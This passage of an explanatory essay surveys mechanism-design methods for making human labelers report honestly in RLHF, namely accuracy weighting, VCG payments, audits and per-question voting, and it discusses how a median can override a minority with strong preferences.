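Suppose a labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first response. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, the error rises to 0.3. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. If every comparison were like this one, an honest labeler would finish with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated.

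Hao and Duan assume that labelers want to maximize their total weight over time. This explains why the median fails in their model, even though it is strategyproof for raters who care about the result. Under a median, the developer uses only one labeler's report, and each labeler wants it to be hers. If everyone else reports 0.4, she can be chosen only if she reports 0.4 too. The labelers can therefore settle on any number, whatever they believe, much like crowd workers paid for agreement.

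But people usually want influence in order to use it, so a labeler who cares about the model could report honestly to build up weight, then exaggerate in the final round, when there are no later rounds in which to lose it. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the related criticism that labelers care about the final model, not just the estimates of people's preferences along the way.

The method also rewards a labeler for predicting customers' preferences, which may differ from her own. If she likes the first response but expects only 30% of customers to agree, her best report is 0.3. Hao and Duan avoid this problem by assuming that she believes customers' preferences follow hers. Rewarding predictions is useful if her role is to provide evidence about customers. If she is there to represent the public, in the authority role that Coyne describes, it makes little sense to take away her influence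 because customers disagree with her.

The guarantee on accuracy takes a long time to become useful. Hao and Duan prove that, over T rounds with N labelers, the total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five labelers and 100 rounds, this allows an average excess of 0.27 per round, though a developer who always guessed 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. The limit falls to 0.027 after 10,000 rounds, which would take 192 years at one round per week. In their simulations, the average excess fell toward zero with their method but not with the mean or the median. The simulated task was summarising Reddit posts, but a computer randomly generated both the labelers' and the customers' preferences.

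*Users as Annotators* (2025) also describes a way to filter and weight labels, but the labels come from ordinary users whom the developer hasn't vetted. The method estimates the quality of their choices from differences in performance between AI models. This could help with careless users, but a strategic user could choose sensibly in most comparisons and lie only in the few she cares about.

### Charging labelers for their influence

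Payment rules can make lying unprofitable. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer then maximises the total reported reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

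Each group pays for the loss it causes the others, which is called a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. In the example with two labelers, suppose each unit of value is worth a dollar and ignore the penalty. Without the first labeler, the developer would select a, which is worth $0.50 to the second. If the first labeler is honest, the developer still selects a, so she pays nothing and keeps her $0.50. If she reports (1, −1), the developer selects b and the second labeler loses $0.50. The first labeler must pay that amount, leaving her with $0.25.

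An honest labeler may also have to pay. Without the second labeler, the developer would select b, which is worth $0.75 to the first labeler. The second labeler's honest report changes the choice to a, which is worth $0.50 to the first, so the second pays the $0.25 difference.

Sun and colleagues prove that some payment is usually necessary. Without one, a group that places at least a little value on every response, but not the same value on all of them, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite. They also tested two lies on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could overstate its size, or it could exaggerate its own preferences and subtract some of the other group's. A group telling the second lie might report twice its own reward minus the other group's, which is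 what the formula for compensatory rating gives for a panel of two.

Both lies benefited the liar when there were no charges, but honesty was best in every case once charges applied. The researchers chose the lies and calculated the gains, so this tests the payment rule, not how people behave. To save computing, they chose the final model from a limited set of blends instead of training a new one for each report.

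Calculating the charges normally requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the developer would have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer could use models saved during the main training run, but then groups might still be able to profit from lying. Or the developer could stop the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but might require the developer to pay some groups.

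Customers may accept charges for influence, but contractors expect to be paid. A developer could pay each contractor a fixed fee minus the charge. The fee doesn't depend on her answers, so it gives her no reason to change them. The deductions might still be hard to explain to a contractor who answered honestly.

Other payment schemes make different assumptions about what people want. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has each labeler divide 100% among several answers according to how much she likes each. It assumes she wants the combined percentages to be close to hers and her own cost to be low, and it sets the costs so that honesty is her best strategy. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) applies payments to advertisers, who already pay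 for influence.

Many labelers may want to earn money with little effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers people who check an AI model's output but may not check it carefully. The developer audits some of their work and pays bonuses. In the main model, their effort rises in proportion to both the bonus and the chance of an audit. In a simulation, the method worked better than methods that ignored these incentives, even when people put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the developer expected.

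The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What labelers want | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of weights | A final model that serves them | Many comparisons from each labeler, and features the model can adjust independently |
| Weighting by accuracy | As much weight as possible over time | Repeated rounds, and data on what customers preferred |
| Charging for influence | A result that suits them, minus what they pay | Labelers who accept charges, and usually extra training runs |
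| Audits and bonuses | Pay, minus the effort of checking | A way to verify some of the answers |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A developer who doesn't know which is most common can easily choose the wrong protection. For example, audits do little about a careful labeler with a political aim, and using the median score doesn't make inattentive labelers read the responses.

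### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting people vote on each question the model will face, instead of on each feature. The method still assumes linear rewards, and every question has two possible answers. The developer uses each person's weights to work out which answer she would choose, and a vote then decides the answer. Exaggerating doesn't help her, because the vote counts only which answer she favors. Switching her vote can only make the answer to that question worse for her, and it doesn't affect the other questions.

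A simple version picks a random person for each question and gives the answer she would choose. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match this method's overall effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. They assume the developer already knows the weights people report, whereas the pessimistic median also accounts for errors in estimating them.

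Their analysis implies that ordinary RLHF can also be strategyproof if labelers answer without random errors and the model is later used on the same mix of questions they answered. Training then has the same effect as letting a randomly chosen labeler answer each question.

This result is compatible with the finding that labelers can gain from false votes under a reward model's Borda count, because the model uses the rewards differently in each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues have the model choose between two responses at a time, with the probabilities the reward model predicts. In the Borda example, training favours whichever of three responses has the highest reward, so a labeler can help her favourite by lowering its closest rival's reward. A developer who trains hard toward the highest reward therefore can't rely on this result for protection against false votes.

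### A minority with strong preferences

The main objection to a median is that it can override a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 100 students train the college-advice chatbot that Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine. Information about grants for low-income students has a value of 4 to each of 40 students and −1 to each of the other 60, who would slightly prefer not to read it. Including the information has a total value of 160 − 60 = 100, but the median is −1, so the chatbot leaves it out.

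More labelers wouldn't help, because if the split stays at 60 to 40, the mean stays at 1 and the median at −1. The preprint's proof of the guarantee for the pessimistic median relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean but not in general. In a case like this, the method can therefore stay far from the best total even with unlimited data.

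The mean would protect the minority only if the majority reported honestly. If students can report anything from −4 to 4, the 60 can each report −4. The reported total is then 160 − 240 = −80, and the chatbot leaves the information out. Strategic reporting therefore removes the mean's advantage over the median here, since both give the same result, and it also makes the labels misleading.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing a random person for each question can also achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total. The worst case is again a small group with strong preferences facing a large majority with weak ones. They didn't find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and AI responses (the last from 2,387 people). In those datasets, the method lost only a limited part of the best total. A developer would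 still have to check for the pattern in each new dataset.

A developer could also set a minimum level of welfare for each person. In the data on AI responses, every method without such a floor left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences left others worse off. The developer would still be maximising a total of reported values, so labelers would again have a reason to exaggerate.

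VCG payments let a minority show how much it cares. If the 40 students acted as one group, they would pay 60 for the loss they cause the others and gain 160. But these students can least afford to pay, and how much someone will pay depends on wealth as well as need.

Sometimes the developer can avoid the conflict by training more than one model. Along with their payment scheme, Park and colleagues propose learning a separate reward model for each person or cluster of similar people. The chatbot could then tell low-income students about grants without showing the information to everyone else, and neither group would need to offset the other's answers. This isn't possible when a single decision applies to everyone, such as which patient gets a kidney.
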